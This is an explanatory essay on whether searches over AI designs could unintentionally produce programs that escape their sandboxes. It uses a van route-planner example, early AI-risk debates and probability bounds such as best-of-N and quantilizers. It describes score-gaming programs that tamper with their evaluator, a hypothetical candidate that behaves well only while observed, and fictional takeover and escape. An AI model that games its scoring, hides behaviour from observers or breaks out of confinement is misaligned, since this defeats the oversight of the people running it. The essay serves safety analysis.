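# Would a Search Over AI Designs Produce a Dangerous One by Accident?

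## What is a search over AI designs, and what would count as a dangerous accident?

Engineers build much of modern AI by search. They write a procedure that produces many candidate programs, measures how well each one does on some task, and keeps the ones that do well. Examples include training a neural network, simulating evolution on a computer, and running a loop in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a piece of code and a test determines which version is kept.

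Nobody writes the winning candidate by hand, so nobody knows beforehand everything it will do. People who study the risks of AI have long disagreed about whether such a search could, without anyone intending it, produce a program that escapes its test environment or does some other serious harm. One view is that it almost certainly could not, because such programs are a tiny fraction of all possible programs. On this view, the real dangers are AI systems that deceive on purpose and people who fail to check. The strength of this argument depends on how the search picks its candidates and on what counts as an accident.

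### How a search works

Suppose a delivery firm wants a program that plans routes for its vans. Each candidate program receives a map and a list of addresses, and returns an order in which to visit them. The firm's engineers test each candidate on a hundred towns in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer where a program can run without affecting the rest of the machine. They score each candidate by the average length of its routes, with shorter routes scoring better. They generate 1,024 candidates and put the best one to work. Selecting one candidate out of 1,024 (2^10) amounts to ten bits of selection pressure.

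The crudest way to generate candidates is random sampling, which draws each program's instructions at random. The odds of drawing each kind of program, before any are scored, are called the search's base distribution, and useful programs tend to be very rare in it. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for small machine-learning programs built from high-school mathematical operations. About one in ten million randomly sampled programs beat the textbook method at linear regression, one of the simplest tasks in the field. They put the figure for some trivial tasks as low as one in a trillion.

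Evolutionary search builds on what it has already found. Real and colleagues kept a population of 100 to 1,000 programs. In each cycle, the computer drew about ten at random, copied the best of them, made a random change to the copy (such as adding an instruction or changing a memory address) and discarded the oldest program. On linear regression, this was five times as efficient as random sampling. On harder tasks, where random sampling found nothing, evolution found small neural networks and the standard method for training them. Evolution can reach a program that random sampling would almost never find because it builds on intermediate improvements, and each small change along the way is fairly easy to find.

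Gradient training, the method behind today's large neural networks, works on one candidate at a time instead of breeding a population. The candidate is a long list of numbers, the network's weights. The procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the score, moves all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats, so each new candidate differs only slightly from the last. When it cannot compute that direction exactly, as with a network that plans van rounds, it can have the network produce several rounds and adjust the weights to make the shorter ones more likely.

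In the newest kind of search, a language model writes the proposals. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The system keeps programs and their scores in a database and picks parents from it, mostly high scorers. The model then reads one parent and proposes a specific edit, or reads several and combines their ideas. The system tests the result, scores it and adds it to the database. These edits are deliberate, unlike the random mutations of classical search, and this changes the base distribution a good deal. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite, so scores played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a structure that had already appeared. Random mutation showed nothing comparable. Their programs were tiny, a few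 commands for an agent on a grid, and the percentages may well differ for larger code. But a language model plainly does not draw evenly from all possible programs. It produces familiar forms more often, so outlandish designs should be rarer, and well-known tricks much more common, than a count of possible programs suggests.

Every search method responds only to the score, and the score is never quite what the designers want. *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for programs that retrieve documents, adds 0.8 times one measure (how many of the relevant documents appear among the first hundred results) to 0.2 times another (how well the top ten are ordered). The evaluator also records how long each program takes, but the formula omits this, so a program that took twice as long would get the same score. The gap can be wider, as when Real and colleagues scored their candidates on a single task with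 a fixed answer and evolution produced a program with the answer written into it. Such a program, which earns a high score without doing the intended task, is an exploit. The researchers had to score each candidate on many tasks, up to a hundred, before evolution produced programs that learned.

The van planners assume that no route will send a driver the wrong way down a one-way street, and that the program will write only to its own folder. These are unstated constraints, which the designers take for granted and neither score nor enforce. Stating such a rule in words has a limited effect. In *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), the instructions to the language model prohibit reading the hidden answer labels or importing the evaluator. Such instructions can make forbidden proposals rarer, but they don't lower the score of a forbidden program that still turns up unless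 the evaluator also checks for it. They have no effect on a search that makes random mutations.

A breakout occurs when a candidate affects something outside the environment its designers meant to confine it to. The term covers both a stray file and a stolen copy of the whole system. Most conceivable breakouts are harmless, and the danger depends on what the program reaches and what it can do there.

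### Three routes to the same breakout

Suppose the engineers mistakenly let candidates write to one folder outside the sandbox. That folder holds the table of road distances that the scoring program uses. When the search finishes, the engineers see in the log that the winning candidate wrote to the folder. This could have happened in at least three ways.

It could have happened by chance. The winner plans short rounds because it groups neighbouring addresses well. It also has an instruction left over from a random mutation, which writes a small amount of data to the folder under a filename that the scoring program never opens. Deleting this instruction would not change the score, so the winner is no more likely to have it than any other candidate was, and the probability that it does is the instruction's frequency in the base distribution.

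Or it could have happened by selection. A mutation overwrites a few entries in the distance table with smaller numbers. The rounds now measure shorter, so the mutant scores better than the other programs and gets copied. Some of its descendants overwrite more of the table and score better still, until the whole population does it. None of these programs represents "the score" or "outside the sandbox", or has any concept of cheating, just as a dandelion that survives mowing by growing flat has no concept of a lawnmower.

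The remaining possibility is that a candidate acts strategically. A thirty-line route planner could not do this, but some candidates are more capable. The programs in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, for example, can call a language model while they run. A van planner of this sort could examine its surroundings, infer that something is scoring it, work out what the distance table is for, and change the table in order to win. It could do this the first time it ran, even if no earlier generation had benefited from the trick. If it found the folder locked, it might look for another way. It might also leave the folder alone while it believed it was being observed, which would make it a deceptive design.

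The log entry is the same whether a feature arose by chance or selection, but researchers can distinguish the two by rerunning the search without the suspected pressure. Real and colleagues did this with harmless features and found that their frequency depended on the training conditions in a way that luck would not explain. Some of their evolved programs added random noise to their own calculations, which helps when training examples are scarce. This feature appeared in 8 of 30 runs with 80 examples and in none of 30 with 800. Another feature, a learning rate that shrinks over time, appeared in all 30 runs with brief training and in 3 of 30 with longer training.

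In the same work, selection fitted a program to the test used to select it. The best evolved program used one set of weights during training and an averaged set during validation, although it had no instruction for recognising which phase it was in. It switched to the averaged weights at the end of every prediction and switched back at the start of every learning step. Validation has no learning steps, so the averaged weights stayed in place. This was legitimate, and human engineers average weights too. But it shows that a program can behave differently under test without representing the test, so a difference in behaviour is not enough to prove that a program is acting strategically.

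Fiction tends to combine the routes. In Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a researcher starts a routine evolutionary search called HQU, which the story makes a descendant of AutoML-Zero. The search finds an unusually good network design through what the narrator calls "a bit of luck", and keeps it because it scores well. Reward then favours agents that solve problems by seizing control of their environment. HQU reads an old web text about a treacherous AI and begins to model itself as that AI. It calculates that controlling its own reward would be worth more than anything it has yet received, and breaks out through a badly coded web form. Luck helps the search find the design, but the breakout is entirely strategic. The story is a fair picture of how selection might lead to a strategist, though as fiction it gives no odds for any of these steps.

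### Why "accident" is a poor word for all three

No engineer at the delivery firm wanted that file changed, so in one ordinary sense all three versions are accidents. A forum post, *Proposal*, recommends this usage, calling the danger from AI that does not share its makers' aims "accident risk", as opposed to misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that the word suggests something nobody could have predicted, when the risk may be painfully obvious but neglected. The people who replied to him disagreed about the term. John Wentworth said that an obvious risk nobody mitigated was just what he understood by an accident. Rohin Shah pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. Rob Bensinger objected that the word sounds minor, and Steven Byrnes wanted some term for a catastrophe that the people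 who switched the system on did not want.

Those are mostly arguments about blame. When the question is what a search will produce, the word "accident" causes a different problem by blurring chance and selection. The rarity of breakouts among all possible programs is a strong reason to doubt that one will happen by chance. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that one will happen by selection, because a search multiplies whatever raises the score, however rare it was at first. Showing that a breakout is unlikely by chance therefore doesn't show that "accidents" are improbable. Conversely, the recorded cases in which automated searches found unintended solutions are often striking, but they are cases of selection and so are not evidence that breakouts happen by chance. The remedies also differ. Correcting the score or locking the folder stops the selected van planner, but it may only lead the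 strategic one to look for another opening.

### Where the dispute began

Much of the disagreement goes back to a phone call on 10 May 2011 between Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute, a small research group that warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. In the published transcript and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky asked why a machine that could calculate the consequences of different actions could not just report them and leave people to act. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself must be safe, and that the machine must not, for instance, turn the whole planet into computing hardware to work out or check a result.

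Karnofsky based his idea on Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. On 18 May he wrote the idea out as a few lines of code. The program goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcome by what the user wants, and reports the action with the best score. This is itself a search over actions. Karnofsky asked which of these functions was supposed to be dangerous. Tallinn said it was the prediction function, which he later compared to a rug under which all the potential problems had been swept. Karnofsky replied that prediction is a calculation like any other, and that people can consider an action without performing it.

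If the predictor is a fixed formula, Karnofsky seems right. But Tallinn had also asked how such a system would handle a very hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and what would guarantee that answering it had no harmful side effects. A predictor that can handle such questions may need to run experiments or write programs, and a final line of code that reports the answer does not control what happens during that work. By late June the two had found where they differed. Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first human-level AI would be an adviser of this kind, free of side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Karnofsky called the wording inexact but close enough. Tallinn gave the same scenario less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

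A year later, in a long critique of the institute titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished a "tool", which calculates the best action and displays it, from an "agent", which calculates the best action and carries it out. He allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately. He also argued that it would not gather data in dangerous ways. It would take its data as given, apart perhaps from a few safe, predetermined ways of fetching more, and would otherwise recommend what to collect and explain why. People could give it more freedom to collect data step by step, as experience showed that this worked as intended.

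Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) objected that no real planner examines every possible action, just as Google Maps does not check every route. A planner uses shortcuts, so its answer depends on which plans the shortcuts make easy to find as well as on how it scores them. Human approval at the end may not help much if nobody can follow the reasons for a plan. Yudkowsky also borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks a planning system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is near and certain, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

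In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky suggested printing out a proposed policy in readable form and adjusting the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful system's internal model might not be in a form people could read. Karnofsky was unpersuaded, since ordinary software routinely makes unfamiliar-looking calculations understandable.

Some of this disagreement arose because the two were discussing different things. Karnofsky's assurance about trickery concerns strategy, and it may be sound for a program with no aims of its own. The disease example is a case of selection, because it requires no aims, only a score that counts a dead patient as cured and a search wide enough to find the plan. Chance in the strict sense hardly came up in 2012. The argument that dangerous designs are too rare for a search to hit upon appeared the following year, in a conversation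 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

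## Why might an accidental breakout be astronomically unlikely?

In that 2013 conversation the argument surfaced only in pieces. Other writers have supplied more of it, and the pieces fit together like this:

1. A seriously harmful breakout takes a long and specific sequence of steps.
2. Programs that contain such a sequence are a tiny fraction of the candidates a search could generate.
3. Nothing in the score favours those programs.
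4. So the search will not come across one.

The argument has to be about seriously harmful breakouts, because some breakouts are very simple. The van planner needed only one stray instruction to write outside its sandbox. If a mutation picks one of 1,024 folders at random and only one is unlocked, it will pick that one about once in 1,024 tries, so a search of any substantial size would probably find it. A program that copies itself to another computer and keeps running there has to get many more things right.

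### Where the premises come from

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, comes closest to stating the argument in full. It discusses how to estimate the chance that an AI system will do something disastrous but extremely rare. Its example is an engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action, and that must never suggest building a doomsday device. The paper argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to "randomly stumble into". A deceptive assistant would suggest one far more often than a benign assistant would, because it would sometimes decide to. An inspector can therefore focus on whether the system might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, without calculating the chance that a benign system causes one by accident.

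This covers the complexity of a catastrophe, the conclusion that nothing will cause one by luck, and the shift to deception. But the researchers are asking how often one finished system would go wrong as its inputs vary, whereas the argument about search is about how often a search would produce a bad system. Knowing that an assistant is safe on all but one request in a trillion would not tell us how many of the other assistants that training could have produced are equally safe. The researchers also warn that even if someone could work out how often a random neural network behaves catastrophically, the figure would be a terrible guide to a trained network, because training does not pick networks at random.

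The best reason to believe that harmful breakouts are complicated comes from Drexler (2015). *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (“MDL” stands for minimum description length) proposed having a powerful AI rewrite itself in as few bits as possible while keeping its ability to learn. Drexler argued that the result would contain no vocabulary, since vocabulary takes many bits to store and is easy to teach later. The system also couldn't guess a vocabulary, because it would have no way of knowing whether to produce Chinese, English or Klingon. Like vocabulary, specific plans aimed at the outside world depend on facts that could easily have been otherwise. To break into a particular computer, for instance, a program needs to know the computer's address and a flaw in its software, and it can't work out either from general intelligence alone.

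In Drexler's scheme, the score also penalizes such plans, because they use up bits without helping on the tests. He considered the objection that a hostile AI might put its plan in parts it needs to pass the tests. He answered that the rewriting process could build a new, simpler part that does the same job and discard the old one without understanding it.

Both points depend on the scheme. An ordinary score, like the length of a van's round, does not penalise useless extras, so harmful plans stay about as common as before. Drexler's learner starts with almost no knowledge, and he conceded that once a system has been given samples of everyday knowledge, it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what else it could infer. A language model that writes candidate programs has been trained on a great deal of text about real networks and their flaws, so its programs can contain facts that a random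 string of bits would almost never contain.

People tend to assert, without counting anything, that dangerous designs are a tiny fraction of all designs. In the LessWrong discussion *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, one contributor considers an AI built to compute as many digits of pi as possible. The contributor finds it far-fetched that this AI would care about taking over the universe to get more digits, and doubts that most designs for a general AI are like that. This is a reasonable intuition about what an AI would want, but not an estimate of how often a search would produce one that wanted something worse.

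### What the five said in 2013

Nobody in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from Open Philanthropy, argued that dangerous designs are too rare for a search to find. The participants came close to that argument several times while discussing other questions, mainly whether safety has to be built into an AI from the ground up. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. Karnofsky brought two people who doubted its strategy: Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

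Amodei asked whether it would be safe to put a good vision module from Google inside a carefully designed AI. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with this if the module came from a well-understood learning method that adjusts numbers and makes no decisions about how to act. He was much more nervous about a "boiling soup of mutating algorithms" that nobody understood and from which programs occasionally broke out of the sandbox. He said very few modern algorithms fitted this description. The only example he named was Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that rewrote its own rules of thumb, and he called it a "maybe". Amodei thought Google was unlikely to build such a thing because it would be bad design.

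Yudkowsky assumed the breakouts in his example and did not say how a mutating program would get out, or how often. The passage therefore shows that he thought such an escape conceivable, but it is not evidence of how likely one is.

Steinhardt then objected to a related scenario, in which a system mutates its policies, tries them in simulation and keeps whichever has worked best thousands of times. He said such a system would not be very dangerous because it would not be very good. A system that accepts policies blindly, without checking how robust they are, "just wouldn't function". Yudkowsky replied that he would like to believe this, but human brains are also just what worked the last few million times. Steinhardt answered that the brain is a poor model for a policy that works 10,000 times and then suddenly does something terrible, because the brain has no small central part whose failure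 would ruin everything.

If Steinhardt is right, blind search is safe because it is weak, regardless of what proportion of programs are dangerous. Evolving whole programs may have been that weak in 2013, but the claim is less secure now that Real and colleagues have found small neural networks, and a way to train them, by mutating programs.

The exchange closest to this argument began when Amodei imagined an AI that was trained inside a game or other virtual world and somehow broke out. He said it might badly misunderstand the world outside because its makers had built in assumptions that held only in the game. Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound like a very world-ending AI. Amodei agreed and said this was his point, since perhaps a large fraction of the AIs that could end the world would make this kind of mistake first. He said, more or less, that there might be "some correlation between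 the AI being safe and it actually working". Yudkowsky answered that the correlation runs in only one direction, because an AI has to work in order to be safe but can work without being safe.

On breakouts by chance, Amodei seems to me to have the better of this.

A candidate that the search picked for its performance inside a sandbox has had no opportunity to become competent at anything outside it, so it will probably flounder if it gets out by luck. Yudkowsky's answer, which applies to more capable systems, is that the world corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct goals in the same way. An AI that believes things fall upwards would soon be destroyed, but one with accurate beliefs and a bad goal would work perfectly well and pass Amodei's filter.

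Steinhardt also remarked that people cannot easily follow the reasoning of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, yet they are confident that it will not build an army of tiny robots. Yudkowsky said that this was because Deep Blue models only the chessboard and was not powerful enough to reason beyond it. Their confidence came from knowing what Deep Blue represents, not from how few chess programs build robots. That is a better reason, but it stops applying as soon as a program starts to model more of the world.

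Amodei granted that "in some mathematical sense" most possible AIs are paperclip maximizers, the stock example of a machine whose goal leaves no room for people. This claim and the view that dangerous designs are rare can both be true, because they concern different sets of programs. Nearly all possible programs do nothing of interest, but harmful goals may well be common among programs capable enough to pursue a goal in the world. As a search gets better at producing capable candidates, the proportion among all programs becomes less relevant to it. Muehlhauser did not expect to answer a version of this question, how the worst designs are distributed around the good ones, through philosophy alone. He thought that people would have to try building the systems to find out.

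Yudkowsky's own worry was that programmers would misunderstand an AI, not that the AI would misunderstand the world. In one of his examples, people ask an AI for the code to run a protein laboratory that could cure malaria. The code they get would work, but it also contains the seed of a small AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The first AI did not exactly hide this, but its explanation was too hard to follow, and people went ahead anyway. Amodei objected that tools for inspecting the AI's predictions ought to show the difference between a future with the small AI and one without it. Whoever is right, the small AI is in the code because it helps to cure malaria, not by luck. The premise about the score rules out that kind of benefit.

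### Counting the programs

Suppose a breakout requires one particular sequence of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, and the search chooses each bit by tossing a fair coin. The chance of getting the whole sequence in one draw is 1 in 2^1000, or about 10^-301. A computer making 10^18 draws every second for a century would make about 3.2 × 10^27 draws, and the expected number of hits would still be only about 3 × 10^-274.

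Making the computer a billion times faster would raise the probability only from 10^-274 to 10^-265. But shortening the sequence would raise it enormously. In the same century, the original computer would, on average, hit any particular 91-bit sequence about once and any particular 80-bit sequence (ten characters) about 2,600 times. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how many bits a breakout requires, and the figure of 1,000 is only an assumption.

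Real programs are far longer than 125 characters. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, counted the programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^8,000,000,000,000 possibilities, or about 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311. He notes that nearly all would crash or get stuck in an endless loop. A tiny fraction would do anything, and a minuscule fraction of those would be AI systems able to design their own successors. Yet he thinks the fraction that could do so is unlikely to be zero, and with so many possibilities, even a minuscule fraction should amount to a great many programs.

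This count applies equally to dangerous programs and useful ones. A search that drew bits by coin toss would never produce a system able to design its successor, a decent chess program, or a planner for delivery vans. Engineers routinely produce useful programs, so their searches cannot be drawing uniformly from the space, and the odds for a uniform draw do not apply to them. Harris builds this into his model, in which one AI designs another through a directed walk in the space of programs, unlike the small random mutations of biology.

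The blogger segyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, makes the same complaint about a 2024 paper by van Rooij and co-authors, which claims to prove that achieving human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. As segyges reads it, the core of the proof is that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, too many for any learning system to do better than chance. Segyges replies that behaviours resemble one another rather than being random draws, which gives a learning process something to follow, and that almost all of the 10^270 possibilities are nonsense that no learner would ever have to consider. Because this kind of count also seems to rule out chatbots, it cannot be trusted to rule out breakouts without some further reason to think that they lie off the paths a search follows. The premise that nothing in the score favours a breakout is supposed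 to supply that reason, and the next section discusses how much the odds change when that premise fails.

When programs are very short, researchers can test every possible one instead of guessing how rare an ability is. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2017) did this in Avida, a simulated world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. Avida's programs are strings of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Of the about 209 billion possible programs eight instructions long, 914 could copy themselves, or roughly one in 228 million. Self-copying is one of the abilities an escaped program would need to spread, though doing it inside Avida is not a breakout.

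A chance of one in 228 million is small, but far larger than 10^-301. A computer testing a million random programs a second would find a self-copier in about four minutes on average. A program's length is a poor guide to its rarity. Specifying one particular program of eight instructions takes about 38 bits, but 914 different programs can copy themselves, so finding one by chance is as likely as guessing about 28 bits correctly. Similarly, if a million-bit program needs only 91 of its bits to be right to break out, the century-long search has a fair chance of finding one. Nobody has done a comparable census for breakouts from a modern sandbox, and nobody could do one by brute force.

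The coin-toss assumption is least accurate when a language model writes the candidates. Such a model can reproduce the opening of a well-known software licence, thousands of bits long, because the text appears many times in its training data. If a well-known method of escaping a certain kind of sandbox appears there nearly as often, the probability that the model will write that method does not depend on its length in bits.

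### Can anyone believe a number so small?

Even someone who finds no fault in the calculation should hesitate to accept 10^-274 as the probability of anything. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster on the condition that the argument is watertight. The argument may have a flaw in its theory, in its model of the problem or in its arithmetic. The full probability therefore has two parts:

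P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

If, for example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a harmful breakout has a one in a hundred chance if it is, then the flawed case contributes 10^-3 × 10^-2, or 10^-5, to the total probability. The case where the argument is sound adds only about 10^-274, which is negligible. The total is therefore at least 10^-5, or one in a hundred thousand, and would be almost the same if the calculation had given 10^-30 or 10^-3000.

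The chance that a fair coin will come up heads 1,000 times in a row is 10^-301, the same as the chance of hitting the 1,000-bit sequence. But a sensible onlooker who saw 1,000 heads in a row would conclude that the coin had two heads. The chance that a coin is two-headed is small, but it is enormously larger than 10^-301, so two-headed coins account for nearly all of the probability of seeing such a run.

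Ord and his co-authors used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Before physicists switched it on, official reports had assessed the risk that its collisions might cause a catastrophe. Ord and his co-authors concluded that the risks were larger than the official estimates, though this does not mean they thought a catastrophe was likely. They disputed that a calculation can establish a probability far smaller than the chance of an error in the calculation.

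The one-in-100,000 chance of a breakout is only an illustration. Someone who put the chance of a flaw at one in a million would get a total of at least one in 100 million. Someone who had just read about language models that write familiar exploits might put the chance of a flaw at one in two and get a total of one in 200. These estimates differ only because each person trusts the premises to a different degree, so the premises deserve the attention. The number of possible programs hardly affects the estimate.

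Calculations of this kind often multiply the probabilities of several steps. This is correct only if the steps are independent, and it is easy to overlook that they may not be. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which an action counts as catastrophic if it is extreme in 20 separate respects at once. If each has a probability of 1 in 100, multiplying them gives 10^-40. But if a single condition makes all 20 extreme together, and that condition arises once in a million cases, the true probability is at least 10^-6, which is 10^34 times as large.

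The researchers give a smaller example of the same mistake. One layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input. The next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. An analyst who models the network one layer at a time, and cannot see that both layers are doing the same calculation, completely misses the connection. The analyst will treat the answers as two independent coin tosses and put the chance of agreement at 50%.

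A breakout's steps might well have a common cause of this sort. If a program happens to include a standard tool for backing up files to every machine on a network, that one accident is enough for it to find an unlocked folder, locate another machine and copy a file to it, because the tool does all three. A program that writes random instructions would seem to need a separate accident for each step. A breakout through the backup tool would still be by chance in the strict sense, provided the tool did not raise the program's score.

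### What testing can add

If the calculation can't be trusted on its own, the delivery firm can also test its winning planner by running it. Say it does 10,000 independent runs and sees no breakout. If the true breakout rate were 3 in 10,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. So the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, when no run has a breakout, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the number of runs.

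This is useful, but it is very far from 10^-274. The firm would need about 3 × 10^274 clean runs to establish that figure by testing. Its test results would not even show that the planner is safe for ordinary use. If its depots then ran the planner ten million times, a breakout rate just under the limit would produce nearly 3,000 breakouts. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about deception: an AI usually spends more time in use than in training, so it could misbehave with a constant probability low enough to stay hidden in training but high enough to make a catastrophe likely eventually.

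Running more tests lowers the smallest probability they can detect only in proportion to the number of tests. A speaker in *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, considers a budget of a billion runs, in which an event with a probability below one in a billion may well never appear. A billion is also small compared with the number of things a system could do. The forum post *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale* describes a fictional company, AllPenAI, that tests its language model a billion times. With a vocabulary of 3,000 words there are about 10^700 possible outputs 200 words long, so the company has seen practically none of them. This count overstates the problem, as the post later acknowledges, because the model would hardly ever produce most of those outputs. Weighting the outputs by how likely they are makes the tested share larger. The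 counting argument needs the same correction, though here it favours the tester.

The centre's researchers hope to estimate the probability of very rare events without observing one, by examining how the network calculates its answers. For example, they might find 20 features that would all have to be active for a catastrophe to occur, and work out how often all 20 are active at once. They describe the project as unfinished, and in their experiments these methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, an older technique that deliberately samples rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

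All of these limits assume that the conditions stay the same. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Steinhardt suspected Yudkowsky of distrusting statistical guarantees altogether. Yudkowsky said that he trusted them for exactly what they guarantee. If 1,000 draws from a barrel have all been good, and each draw is independent and from the same barrel, he accepted that the next has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. (That is a best guess for the next draw, and the 95% limit would be about 3 in 1,000.) He doubted that 10,000 trials in simulation followed by one in the real world are all draws from the same barrel, a problem he called context change.

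Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy only because it has no other way to make them smile. It does this 10,000 times without fail, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers everything in smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible, since a system with such a crude view of the world would have failed long before. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, and that the programmers had been mistaken about what it was doing. Steinhardt still objected that things change all the time, and that a system that could not cope with change would never have got so far.

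Steinhardt's reply works somewhat against the worry that a capable system will suddenly fail, since such a system must have handled many changes as it developed. It works much less well against a breakout by chance, because a leftover instruction that does nothing for the score can survive the search without ever having worked. For example, the winning van planner might contain an instruction to write to a folder that does not exist on the test machine. The instruction would fail harmlessly on every test run, and the firm could record 10,000 clean runs, or ten billion. But if the folder exists on the depot's computer, the planner will write to it on the first morning.

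## How much does selection change the odds?

The argument from rarity assumes that the score gives breakouts no advantage. But the van planner raised its score by shrinking the distances in its own table. When a breakout raises the score, the search makes it more common than it was in the base distribution. In the simplest kind of search, which draws candidates independently and keeps the best, there is a firm limit to how much more common it can become.

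### Keeping the best of N

Let b be the probability that one candidate drawn from the base distribution is a breakout, and suppose the search draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner can be a breakout only if at least one of the N candidates is. The probability that at least one of them is cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so:

P(winner is a breakout) ≤ N × b

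This holds for any score, even one that rewards breakouts above all else. Each bit of selection pressure can therefore at most double the probability of a breakout. The delivery firm, which keeps the best of 1,024 designs, can make a breakout at most 1,024 times as likely as in a single draw. If the breakout needed the 1,000-bit sequence from the coin-toss calculation, its probability would still be at most 1 in 2^990.

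Suppose b is 10^-12. A search that draws a million candidates has at most a one in a million chance of ending with a breakout. For a search that draws 10^13 candidates, the bound is 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. That search will draw ten breakouts on average, and the chance that it draws at least one is about 99.995%. If breakouts outscore everything else, one of them will almost certainly win, but if breaking out has no effect on the score, the chance that a breakout wins is still 10^-12, because each breakout is no more likely to win than any other candidate.

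The losing candidates matter too, because the engineers have to run every candidate to score it. All ten breakouts would therefore affect something outside the sandbox before anyone had picked a winner. The expected number of breakouts during the search is N × b, whatever the score measures, so a large enough search can have a breakout by chance even though its final product is almost certainly clean.

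N × b is a worst case. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out the exact probabilities. They were studying language models that write N answers and return the one with the highest reward, but the mathematics fits any search of this form. Let F be the probability that a random candidate scores no higher than a particular program, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two programs tie, then:

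P(that program wins) = F^N − (F⁻)^N

When the pool is large, the effect of selection depends steeply on how well the breakout scores. In the delivery firm's search, a rare breakout that beats 99% of candidates is about one twenty-eighth as likely to win as it was to turn up in a single draw, because the pool nearly always contains something better. One that beats 99.9% of candidates is about 370 times as likely to win, and one that beats everything is almost the full 1,024 times as likely.

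Researchers often summarize the effect of such a selection with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far, on average, the winners' distribution has moved from the base. Beirami and colleagues showed that the usual formula for N draws, ln N − (N − 1)/N, gives an upper limit and not the exact value, as earlier papers had claimed. For a million draws, the limit is about 18.5 bits. One weakness of the divergence as a safety measure is that rare events barely affect an average. If selection raised the probability of a breakout from 10^-12 to 10^-6, that millionfold increase would add only about 0.00002 bits.

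### Selecting less hard

One way to keep the multiplier small is to avoid always choosing the best candidate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system that does this, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If it searches for the most profitable action, it might well find one that causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in a base distribution by score, discards all but the top fraction q, and picks at random from those left, so that common actions stay more likely than rare ones.

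Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. Cutting the distribution down to its top fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times the harm it does. If no term in the sum grows by more than 1/q, neither does the total:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base distribution ÷ q

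A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of the base distribution is, on average, at most 1/q times as harmful as the base, so one that picks from the top tenth is at most ten times as harmful. The same bound holds for the best of N draws, with N in place of 1/q. Designers fix q in advance, but N tends to grow whenever computing gets cheaper.

Taylor also proved that this is the best guarantee available to anyone who knows only the average harm of the base distribution. In Carey's version of the proof, an adversary puts all the hidden harm on the action whose probability the strategy has increased by the largest factor. The best defence is to raise the probability of every favoured action by the same factor, as a quantilizer does. If a strategy takes an action that never occurs in the base distribution, the adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large.

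The guarantee fails if hidden benefits can offset hidden harms. Suppose half of the actions in the base do unmeasured good and the other half do an equal amount of unmeasured damage, so the average harm is zero. If the damaging half scores better, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 will keep exactly that half.

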